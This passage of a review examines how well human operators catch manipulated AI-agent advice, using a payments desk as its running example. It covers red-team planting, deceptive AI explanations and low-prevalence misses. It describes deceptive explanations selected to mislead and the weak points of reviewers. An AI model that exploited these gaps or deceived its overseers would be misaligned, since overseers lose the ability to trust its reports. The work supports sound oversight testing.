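However, people said they had not noticed a manipulation in 66% of tasks when overseeing an agent, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item or tab that the agent had chosen. People still avoided more manipulations when overseeing than when working alone, partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

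Every website in the experiment contained a manipulation, so the results don't show how often the same people would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong. The researchers also chose the agent that did best in their earlier tests. It avoided many of the manipulations without help, so some of the improvement came from the agent rather than its overseers. Because the manipulations came from the websites, the results may not apply when an attacker has altered the agent's own advice.

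### The same advice in a different format

The way an AI presents its advice can change how much people rely on it, even when nobody means to deceive them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

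Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other formats produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. The formats differed more when the AI was wrong. Radiologists repeated its wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis. With the list, they repeated the AI's wrong first choice in 63% of cases when the explanation was accurate and 80% when the explanation was also wrong.

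Radiologists followed a correct first choice on the list in 75% to 88% of cases, compared with 91% to 94% for correct advice with step-by-step reasoning. The list therefore made them worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more willing to follow the AI. The researchers suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

The difference between formats may be smaller than it appears. The AI was wrong about five patients when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list and four when it gave step-by-step reasoning, so the radiologists did not all face the same errors. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may also have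 reached it independently.

Even so, detection can change for reasons other than the faults testers planted. If the vendor replaced the payments agent's one-line notes with a list of possible concerns, operators might catch fewer fraudulent invoices even though no attacker had done anything. Testers should keep the format of the notes the same across the cases they want to compare.

### The comparison that would answer the question

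To find out whether misleading explanations make a fault harder to spot, testers would need to show three versions of the same wrong recommendation. For the £18,000 invoice with the wrong bank account, some operators would see only the recommendation to release the payment. Others would also see an ordinary note, like those the agent has written when it was mistaken. The rest would see the recommendation with a note written to make them less likely to check.

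Each operator would see only one version of each invoice, and the versions would rotate so that every group handled the same mix. Clean invoices would carry the same three kinds of note, because otherwise operators could learn that a persuasive note means fraud.

Suppose operators caught 60% of the planted invoices with no note, 45% with an ordinary note and 45% with a misleading one. The drop would then come from having any note at all, and the attacker's wording would have added nothing. If operators caught only 25% with the misleading note, its wording would account for a further drop of 20 percentage points. Operators' decisions on the clean invoices would show whether the notes made them worse at telling good payments from bad (a lower d') or only more willing to approve everything (a higher c).

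The closest existing experiment is in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,192 people rated how true 20 statements were, on a scale from one to five, before and after seeing a verdict from GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation.

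When an AI called false news headlines true without explaining why, belief in them rose by 0.71 points. A misleading explanation raised it by another 0.32. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, but bad logic made no significant difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, as measured by how much they changed people's ratings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already thinks a headline is false can't lower their rating much when the AI correctly says it is false, but can raise it a lot when the AI says it is true.

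The study has no group that saw an explanation that came from an honest mistake, and it isn't obvious what such an explanation would look like. The researchers produced the misleading explanations by having GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "This is TRUE because..." for a false headline. A model that had mistaken the headline for a true one might have written much the same thing. But the researchers then selected the explanations that ranked best on an automated measure and checked them by hand. An attacker could also do this, whereas explanations that result from honest mistakes aren't selected to mislead.

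| Study | Wrong advice without explanation | Wrong advice with ordinary explanation | Wrong advice with misleading explanation | Sound advice included | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Yes | No separate group | Yes | Yes | Belief in a statement |
| Fan and colleagues | No separate group | No separate group | Yes | Yes | Trust rating |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Yes, or with a very brief one | Yes | No | Yes | Diagnosis |
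| Sabour and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in conversation | Yes, from a neutral assistant | Preference ratings |

This design would still test only the attacker's wording. To test the attacker's choice of case, the payments team would need to keep the notes the same and compare a random sample of the agent's real mistakes with invoices the red team picked because they were hard to check. That comparison may well produce the larger difference, since difficulty varied so much even among the ordinary defects in the programming study.

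### Why the score depends on the red team

Suppose the payments agent makes three kinds of mistake equally often, and operators catch 95% of the wrong amounts, 75% of the duplicate invoices and 10% of the payments to a supplier's outdated account. Their overall hit rate is 60%. If an attacker learns that operators rarely notice outdated accounts and exploits only that weakness, the hit rate will be closer to 10%. If a clumsy attacker inflates the amounts instead, it will be 95%. The hit rate for deliberate manipulation can therefore be higher or lower than the hit rate for random mistakes. An attacker may also find a weakness that the agent's own mistakes never exposed.

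Planted cases are a better guide to attacks because someone has chosen them, but the result then depends on who chose them. A hit rate of 90% means operators caught 90% of what a particular team wrote in the time it had. If two colleagues wrote the cases in an afternoon from a list of common frauds, the score is weak evidence of how operators would do against an attacker who has spent a month reading the desk's email.

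The effort put into manipulated advice can change a test's result even when the operators stay the same. In the exam-question experiment, Fan and colleagues had other language models check and rate the explanations, then removed the ones that seemed least trustworthy before any participant saw them. Without this screening, participants would presumably have trusted the wrong answers less and seemed harder to fool.

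The detectability check, by contrast, raises the score, because it removes the cases an attacker would most like to use. If the red team writes 20 cases, the experts reject eight as undetectable and operators catch nine of the remaining 12, their hit rate is 75%. They would probably have caught fewer than half of the original 20. The company should report the number of rejected cases along with the hit rate, because the hit rate leaves out manipulation that no operator could detect.

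The report on an exercise should also say who wrote the planted cases, what they knew about the desk, how long they spent and whether they tried the cases on anyone first. It helps to have two people or teams write cases separately and to give the hit rate for each. If operators catch 90% of one team's cases and 55% of the other's, reporting only the 72.5% average would hide the gap between them, which is the most important result.

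The same problem affects comparisons over time. If the hit rate rises from 60% in spring to 80% in autumn, the operators may have improved or the red team may have run out of ideas. Testers can reduce this doubt by writing all the cases before the first round and randomly assigning them to rounds.

Adding psychological techniques to a hidden aim made little difference in most of these experiments, while difficulty and concealment made a large difference. A red team may therefore get harder cases from a former member of the payments desk, who knows which checks people skip, than from an expert in persuasion.

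## Does an exercise overstate detection because real manipulation is rare?

An exercise probably does overstate detection, although the best evidence comes from people searching images rather than reviewing an agent's advice. Testers need enough planted cases to calculate a hit rate, so an exercise usually contains far more bad advice than ordinary work does. Many of the experiments described so far also contained far more, such as the one with exam questions, in which most of the AI's answers were wrong. On the payments desk, an attacker may have manipulated only one recommendation in 1,000.

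People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target, which on the payments desk is the share of recommendations that are faulty or manipulated.

### How rarity changes a search

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Such experiments are laborious, because at 1% each of the 12 observers had to search 2,000 images to encounter 20 targets. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

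Rarity can cause misses in several ways. People may stop searching sooner because longer searches have rarely found anything. They may adopt a higher criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they call something a target. They may also look in the wrong places because their attention goes to objects that resemble the targets they see most often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that in some tasks, people get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it too early.

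*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1% to 30% of images contained a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by about 1.8 times the usual spread between people, a very large shift. Their sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals showed much the same effect as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies had the most extreme results and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

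None of those comparisons went below 1%, where the payments desk would be. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer items in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect X-ray images of bags. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often the particular item appeared, not just on how often any illegal item did. An operator who catches a duplicate invoice every week could therefore still be poor at spotting a changed bank account, which might turn up once a year.

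### Radiologists and screeners

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. The researchers gave fictitious patient names to 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and added them to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The researchers spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, but its prevalence still rose from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours. This time they knew they were in a study, and half of the cases they read showed cancer.

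The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. Faintness doesn't explain most of the extra misses at work, because all six readers found the same seven of the 15 missed cancers in the session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases at work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

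Those rates imply that c fell from about 0.16 at work to −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists needed less evidence to raise an alarm. They also imply that d' rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the figures for normal work combine the decisions of 14 people with different thresholds.

The test session differed from normal work in prevalence, and the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful. Which difference was responsible hardly matters to a company planning an exercise, because a simulation usually differs from ordinary work in both ways. A hospital relying only on the test session would have estimated its miss rate at 12%.

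Airport screeners miss rare targets too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave 125 new screeners three blocks of images in which at most 5% contained a target, then one block in which half did, and a final block in which targets were rare again. The screeners received feedback in the block with frequent targets but not in the three before it, which may partly explain the difference in detection.

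### Threat image projection

Many airports plant targets in live work all the time, using a system called threat image projection. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain how it works:

1. The software picks a fictional threat, such as a gun, from a library and merges it into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. For hold baggage, which screeners often check without seeing the passenger, it can show a complete fictional bag instead.
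2. The screener has a limited time to raise an alarm.
3. A message immediately tells the screener that they found or missed a fictional threat. If they raise an alarm on a bag without one, a message tells them that too.
4. The software adds the result to the screener's individual record, from which managers calculate a hit rate.
5. Screeners whose hit rate falls below a set minimum have to retrain. At many airports, EU rules also require them to pass an image test before they return to work.

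Even with this much planting, the records can be an unreliable measure of how well an individual detects threats. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months, with about one fictional threat for every 50 bags. By the end, the correlation between screeners' hit rates on even-numbered and odd-numbered days was only 0.33, so a screener who did well on one set of days often did not on the other. One likely reason is that the images were easy and nearly everyone had a high hit rate.

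The records were much more consistent for 74 hold-baggage screeners who saw harder images, about one for every 30 bags. The correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Half of the fictional bags were harmless, so the researchers could also measure a proper false-alarm rate. The cabin system can't provide one, because it logs alarms on a real gun and on a hairdryer in the same way.

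The method also depends on inserted threats looking like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images taken from the machines at their own airport. Based on average ratings, 24% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. About a third of the images (34%) had at least one of these problems. They were far more common when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

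The screeners knew that every image contained a fictional threat and had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws, so a busy screener would presumably notice fewer flaws. Before considering particular flaws, they rated only 14% of the images as looking artificial. But a screener who learns to recognise the flaws can score well without getting any better at finding weapons. Staff on the payments desk could likewise learn to recognise planted invoices if the same colleague uploaded every one at seven in the morning. The hit rate would then overstate how well they detect real manipulation, however rarely the testers planted a case.

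### What planted targets do to the search for real ones

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether planted targets help people find real ones. It also shows how an exercise can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Each student did two blocks of 250 ordinary searches, with a T in 10% of them and no feedback. One block also included 50 extra searches with feedback, in which students saw whether there had been a T and, if so, saw it circled. For 50 students, all the extra searches contained a T and came at random points in the block. For the other 52, the extra searches came in a row halfway through the block, and half of them contained a T.

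Scattering extra Ts through the block raised the share of searches containing a T from 10% to 25%. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches when the block included extra ones, and the researchers detected no difference in benefit between the two arrangements. Students also searched longer before deciding that there was no T, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. The false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2% throughout.

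In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O. People got better at finding a letter the more often it was used as the inserted target. When all the inserted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse was true when all were Os. People again took longer before answering that there was no target, but the extra time did not help them find the letter that was never inserted.

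Eye-tracking in the third experiment suggested why. The 32 participants found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when the block also contained inserted ones, and 68.0% when it did not. With insertions, they did not inspect more objects when there was no target, but they looked first at objects that resembled the letter inserted most often, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

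The fourth experiment is the most relevant to a covert exercise. For 38 of its 81 participants, the inserted searches gave no feedback and looked exactly like the ordinary ones. These participants still got better at finding the letter inserted most often. Becker and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from people sensing that targets are more common, although they inferred this from the results. If they are right, repeatedly getting bad advice is enough to make operators more watchful, even if they don't know about the exercise.

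It isn't clear whether planted targets make people more discerning or just more suspicious. Becker and colleagues had too few false alarms to calculate d' (sensitivity) or c (response bias). In earlier research, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The students' task, searching for a T, is also much simpler than reviewing invoices.

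### One planted case in 20, or one in 1,000

The payments company has to choose how often to plant a case. The table assumes a desk of ten operators who each review 100 recommendations a day, and an attacker who has already manipulated one recommendation in 1,000.

| | 1 planted case in 20 | 1 planted case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases for each operator | 5 a day | 1 every 10 working days |
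| Time for one operator to review 40 planted cases | 8 working days | 400 working days |
| Time for the whole desk to review 40 planted cases | Less than 1 working day | 40 working days |
| Bad recommendations, planted and real | About 51 in 1,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |

If one invoice in 20 were planted, the company could have a usable hit rate for every operator in under two weeks. But operators who are used to seeing at most one apparent fraud every couple of weeks would see several a day, and would soon start opening every supplier's record. Catching a planted case might also make them check the next few invoices more carefully, as a visible failure seemed to do briefly in the programming study.

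If one in 1,000 recommendations were manipulated, operators would behave much as they usually do, but collecting 40 cases for one person would take well over a year and a half. By then the vendor would have updated the agent, and some of the operators would have left. Combining results across the desk shortens the wait to two months but leaves only about four cases per person.

Planting manipulated recommendations too often could cause a large error. In the exercise with 200 recommendations, a fifth of them planted, Operator A had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose that A's criterion is 0.44 higher on the live desk, the difference between the radiologists' normal work and their test session, and that d' stays the same. A's hit rate would then be about 53% and the false-alarm rate about 4%. A would raise about 80 false alarms for each manipulated payment caught, down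 from the 143 estimated earlier. The desk would delay fewer payments to honest suppliers, but nearly half of the manipulated payments would go through. The figure of 0.44 comes from different people doing a different job, so this example only illustrates how an exercise could overstate detection.

Telling operators in a simulation that fraud is rare may not restore their usual habits. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites research finding that expectations formed from experience affect a search differently from expectations based on instructions. The warm-up with clean invoices is a better way to recreate normal conditions, if it is long enough. Becker and colleagues similarly started each block of their first experiment with 50 practice searches in which targets were rare.

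Testers can also estimate the overstatement directly by using the same cases in a simulation and in live work, as Evans and colleagues did. On the payments desk, half of the operators could review the 40 cases in a simulation while the other half encountered them one at a time in live work over several months. If the first group caught 75% and the second caught 50%, the company should plan for a 50% detection rate.

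An easier check is to calculate the hit rate separately for operators' first planted cases, because no earlier case can have put them on guard. If 20 operators catch 40% of their first cases (eight of 20) but 70% of the later ones, the exercise has probably made them more watchful. The testers would need to rotate which case comes first, so that the first cases are no harder than the rest.

Airports deal with the mismatch by running the exercise continuously. Every ordinary shift includes fictional threats, so a screener's hit rate at one fictional threat in 50 bags reflects normal working conditions. But it measures only how well the screener detects threats like those in the library. Becker and colleagues' second experiment suggests that a screener could become very good at finding those and still be as likely as before to miss a new kind of weapon. A payments desk that always planted changed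 bank accounts would have the same problem with duplicate invoices.

### From images to written advice

Caruso and colleagues' analysis covers only visual search, so applying its results to an agent's recommendations involves some guesswork. Still, the tasks have a lot in common. Like an invoice, a mammogram stays on the screen until the person checking it moves on, whereas the signals in classic vigilance studies soon disappeared, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A baggage screener clears a bag or rejects it, usually leading to a hand search, much as an operator releases a payment or holds it and phones the supplier.

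Operators who almost never meet fraud therefore seem likely to check less and need more evidence before they hold a payment. They may also look in the wrong places, but that is more speculative. In Becker and colleagues' third experiment, people's eyes went to shapes that resembled a familiar target. Similarly, an operator who has seen a few frauds involving account numbers might compare those carefully and stop looking at dates and amounts, but an experiment with letters can't establish that.

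The payments operators also work at a much slower pace, with about four minutes for an invoice. Screeners often take only about six seconds over an image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). The operators start with a recommendation to release the payment, whereas the students looking for a T had no advice to follow. An agent that is nearly always right could strengthen the effect of rarity, because its record would give operators a second reason to expect that nothing is wrong.

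Without feedback, the effect could be weaker or even reverse. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised the criterion much more when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they sometimes count more things as targets as real targets become rarer. On the payments desk, an operator who has seen no fraud for months might begin to hold invoices over trivial oddities. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split in visual search. Misses rose as targets became rarer among 106 people who received feedback. Among 98 who received none, false alarms rose reliably but misses did not.

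The payments operators hear more about their false alarms than their misses. If they hold a genuine payment, the supplier confirms the account within minutes and may complain, but they may hear nothing for weeks after releasing a fraudulent one. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them raise too many alarms. Hearing mostly about false alarms would presumably make operators raise too few, but the experiments described here did not test that.

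Testers should therefore give operators the same feedback during an exercise as they get at work. If operators were told the result after every invoice, they would mostly learn that payments were fine, which could make them more willing to approve the next one. If they got messages only after planted cases, as happens after fictional threats at an airport, the messages would remind them that fraud occurs.

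### Fatigue and repeated approval

A short exercise can also overstate detection because the operators are fresh. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 review and position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Agents also produce plans, reasons and records of their actions faster than anyone can read them, and the person checking them often has their own work to finish with the same agent. The review draws on earlier research and users' accounts, and reports no new experiment. It makes a good case that attention will decline, but doesn't show how much less likely an operator is to catch a fraud at the hundredth approval of the day than at the first.

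Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking how often people disagree with the agent. Disagreement may fall because the agent has improved or because the operator has stopped checking. Planted errors, which they call canaries, can help tell these apart, since a careful operator should still catch them. An organisation could respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining.

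They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge people's performance. A measure also tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Operators who knew their bonus depended on canaries might learn to recognise them, as some screeners recognise fictional guns.

To measure fatigue, the payments team could plant cases of similar difficulty at different times of day and vary which operators get them early or late. A simulation would have to last a full shift, with the usual number of invoices, to measure the same effect. If operators catch 70% of planted cases in the first hour and 45% in the last, a one-hour exercise at nine in the morning would overstate detection for most of the day.

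## How much can a test in one deployment establish?

Suppose the payments company plants five manipulated invoices for each of its 20 operators over several weeks, and the operators catch 70 of the 100. The catch rate may be different for next month's invoices, next year's staff or a real attacker, so the managers could be wrong if they report that the desk catches 70% of manipulated payments. The usual statistics account for only part of this uncertainty.

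### Seventy catches out of 100

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. If the 100 decisions were independent, like coin tosses, the textbook formula would give a range from about 61% to 79%:

hit rate ± 1.96 × √[hit rate × (1 − hit rate) / number of planted cases]

But each operator made five of the decisions. An operator who never opens the supplier's record will probably miss most of them, and the testers learn little from the fifth miss that they didn't know after the fourth. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of consistency in 17 phishing exercises involving 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one in 20.0% of cases, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. The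 researchers attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences between people.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains how to allow for this. The paper is about software that sorts texts, where one person has often written several of the texts, but the same arithmetic works for operators who each review several invoices. It uses a "design effect", which is the factor by which the overlap increases the variance of the result:

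design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the number of planted cases per operator, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one operator's results. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the operator's others, and 1 if each operator catches either all of their cases or none. With five cases per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The 100 decisions then give about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 58% to 82%.

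The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and testers should estimate it from their own results. The phishing records imply a correlation of about 0.11 between one email and the next, which would give a design effect of about 1.4. However, those emails often arrived months apart, and an operator is probably more consistent across five invoices in the same few weeks.

The table shows what happens if testers spread 100 planted cases over more or fewer people, assuming a correlation of 0.2 and a hit rate of 70%.

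| Operators | Planted cases each | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 61% to 79% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.2 | 83 | 60% to 80% |
| 20 | 5 | 1.8 | 56 | 58% to 82% |
| 5 | 20 | 4.8 | 21 | 50% to 90% |

The best remedy is therefore to test more people, but a single site soon runs out of operators. With 20 operators and a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of planted cases would provide no more information than 100 independent ones (20 divided by 0.2). Anglin calculates that estimating a rate of 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 independent cases.

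This limit applies if the company wants to predict how similar people would do, including those it hires next year. If it only wants to know about the 20 people now on the desk, it has tested all of them, so the differences between them add no sampling error, and testing each person on more cases would keep narrowing the interval.

The textbook formula also works badly with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%. In some of Anglin's simulations, its "95%" intervals contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, works much better. For the 20 operators, it runs from about 56% to 81% after a further correction for the small number of people.

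The textbook formula and the Wilson interval differ most when operators miss nothing. If they catch all 30 planted cases, the textbook formula gives a miss rate of 0% to 0%. As *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out, this implies certainty just because no failures occurred. Operators who miss one case in ten would still catch 30 independent cases in a row about 4% of the time, so a miss rate of about 10% remains possible. The Wilson interval includes that rate, since its upper end is 11%.

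Decisions can share invoices as well as operators. Suppose all 20 operators receive the same five planted invoices, and 19 catch the first, 18 the second, 16 the third, 12 the fourth and five the fifth. The hit rate is 70%, but it would be 81% without the hardest invoice and 64% without the easiest. These 100 decisions are therefore weak evidence of how often operators would catch a sixth invoice. Testers should write more invoices than any one operator sees, and use a statistical model that allows for differences between both operators and invoices.

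Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used such a model in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to compare four screens for approving an agent's actions. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious actions. One screen listed the agent's steps in time order. Another gave the same facts and also stated the combined effect of the steps, such as that an attachment contained data the user had said not to send. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 malicious actions with the list and 29 of 120 with the combined statement. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the combined statement, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with 960 decisions in total, the study could not establish which of the two screens was safer.

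### When the second set of cases is easier

If the hit rate rises between spring and autumn, the autumn cases may have been easier, and the managers may credit a training course that had no effect. Differences in difficulty can change the hit rate a lot. In the programming study, success on silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

Companies that send fake phishing emails have the same problem. Slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%, but such rates mean little without knowing how convincing each email was. NIST therefore developed the Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how it works.

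The rater first counts the cues in the email that could give it away. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, such as spelling mistakes, a hidden web address and a sense of urgency, and every instance counts separately. One to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many".

The rater then judges how well the email's story fits the people who will receive it, which the guide calls premise alignment. Four features make the story more convincing: it imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipients' jobs, matches current events, and makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click. A fifth feature, previous training or warnings, makes the email easier to detect. Each gets an even score from 0 to 8:

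premise alignment = sum of the first four scores − score for training and warnings

A total of 18 or more is strong, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak. The two ratings together give the difficulty of detection.

| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
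| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose an email asking the payments desk to update a supplier's bank account has ten cues. It scores 8 for imitating a process, 6 for relevance, 2 for current events and 4 for worry. If the desk has had no training, the total is 20 and the email is very difficult to detect. A clear warning to the desk about changed bank accounts would subtract 6 points, lowering the total to 14 and making the same email moderately difficult to detect.

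Testers would have to adapt the scale for an agent's recommendations. The cues in a phishing email are mostly in the email itself, while the evidence against a planted payment may be in a record that the operator has to open. A scale for the payments desk might therefore include how many records an operator must compare and how well the agent's note fits normal work. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents recognise risky situations, offers other features to rate, including how heavily a scenario disguises the risk and how much harmless activity surrounds it.

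A rating is still someone's judgement, and the person making it knows which invoice is fake. Dawkins and Jacobs advise raters to be consistent and to adapt the method to their organisation, but neither step proves that the ratings are right. Testers should compare the ratings with what operators actually catch. If operators catch more of the "very difficult" invoices than the "moderately difficult" ones, the scale needs revising.

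Rotating the cases doesn't depend on ratings at all. The testers randomly divide the operators into two groups and write two sets of cases. One group gets set 1 in spring and set 2 in autumn, while the other gets them in the opposite order. The results might look like this:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% (set 1) | 80% (set 2) |
| Group B | 75% (set 2) | 65% (set 1) |

The average across both groups rose from 67.5% to 72.5%, an improvement of five points. If the company looked only at group A, it would see an improvement of 20 points, but 15 of those points reflect set 2 being easier. Operators caught 77.5% of set 2 on average and 62.5% of set 1. With ten people in each group, a five-point improvement could easily be chance. Rotation also works only if group B hasn't heard about set 1 from group A over the summer.

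### When experts disagree about the right answer

To measure a hit rate, testers must know which recommendations an operator should reject, and sometimes that is a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used three language-model personas as stand-ins for human reviewers and asked them to label the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.52.

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

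kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose two experts each reject 30 of the same 100 invoices and agree on 80 of the 100. If they had chosen their rejections independently, we would expect them to both reject 9% of the invoices and both approve 49%, for a total agreement of 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Turan used a version that allows for more than two reviewers.

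People also disagree about whether an agent acted safely. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of human annotators read complete records of agents at work and labelled each safe or unsafe. They gave the same label to 128 of 160 records, or 80%.

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it can be very low even when reviewers nearly always agree. Two reviewers for *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, judged whether 200 agent actions were correct. They agreed on 95.5%, but kappa was only 0.173. One had marked 197 actions correct and the other 192, so chance alone would have produced about 94.6% agreement. The low value also reflected a real dispute over whether an action could be correct if the agent had substituted something safer. Nearly all the recommendations on a payments desk are sound, so testers there should report percentage agreement as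 well as kappa.

Disagreement matters less when there is a fact to check, such as whether a bank account is real, which the supplier can eventually confirm. Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument for this reason. But two experienced managers may disagree about releasing a genuine payment that lacks a purchase order. If the hardest of the five invoices described earlier is such a case, the desk's hit rate is either 70% or 81%, depending on which manager the testers ask.

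*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate phones, used a good procedure for such disputes. Two human experts labelled the agents' actions without seeing each other's answers, the reference labels or the names of the models. They could flag a case as ambiguous. The researchers calculated agreement from these labels before a third expert settled the disputes.

The payments testers could ask the experts in their detectability check to do the same. They should remove cases that remain disputed, or give the hit rate both with and without those cases. This makes the answer key more consistent, but it could still be wrong, because three managers from the same company may share a mistaken idea of what a fraudulent invoice looks like. The *DelegationBench* paper likewise warns that agreement between two reviewers from one laboratory doesn't establish the truth about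 agents' actions in general.

### What controlled tasks leave out

In most of the experiments described so far, one person made one decision about one piece of advice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes a much messier process. Its researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers who used software agents for professional work, and found four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving an agent a task, developers restricted what it could do, for instance by listing things it must never delete.
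- They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces that they could test separately.
- They occasionally watched the agent at work, although most rarely did.
- Afterwards, they reviewed the result, ran tests and asked for corrections.

A test that shows an operator a finished recommendation measures only part of the last step. It can make oversight look worse than it is, because a developer who overlooks a fault in the code may still catch it when the code fails a test. Colleagues also affect how carefully an operator checks. One developer read and approved every line because other people had to make decisions in meetings based on how the code worked. A volunteer who will never have to explain the code to anyone has less reason to be as thorough.

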